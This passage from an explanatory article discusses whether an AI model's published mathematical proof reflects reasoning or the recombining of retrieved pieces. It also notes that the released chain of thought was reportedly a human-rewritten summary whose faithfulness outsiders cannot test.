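The result rules out the simplest version of the retrieval view, in which a model can only reproduce solutions it has seen. Kambhampati's version is easier to defend. A model could retrieve many familiar pieces of argument and combine them, and Kambhampati, who welcomed the result, sees no need for "extra magic" to explain it. But if the pieces fit so well that each step follows from the last, the model is doing something very close to what most people mean by reasoning. The remaining disagreement is about how the model chooses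 the pieces, and we can learn little about that from a finished proof.

The proof is the model's answer, and readers can check it without knowing anything about the chain. Bubeck said that OpenAI had also released the chain, but Quanta Magazine reported that the release was a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had made with Codex, another OpenAI model. Such a summary can leave out the failed attempts, repeated passages and steps that don't make sense, which one would want to examine.

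Researchers couldn't determine whether the chain was faithful just by reading the original text. They would have to delete or change steps, as they did with smaller models, and see whether the model still found the proof. Outsiders can't do that while the company keeps the chain private. We also can't infer from a single success how often the model fails on similar problems, so it can't show the reliability that Linzen asks for.
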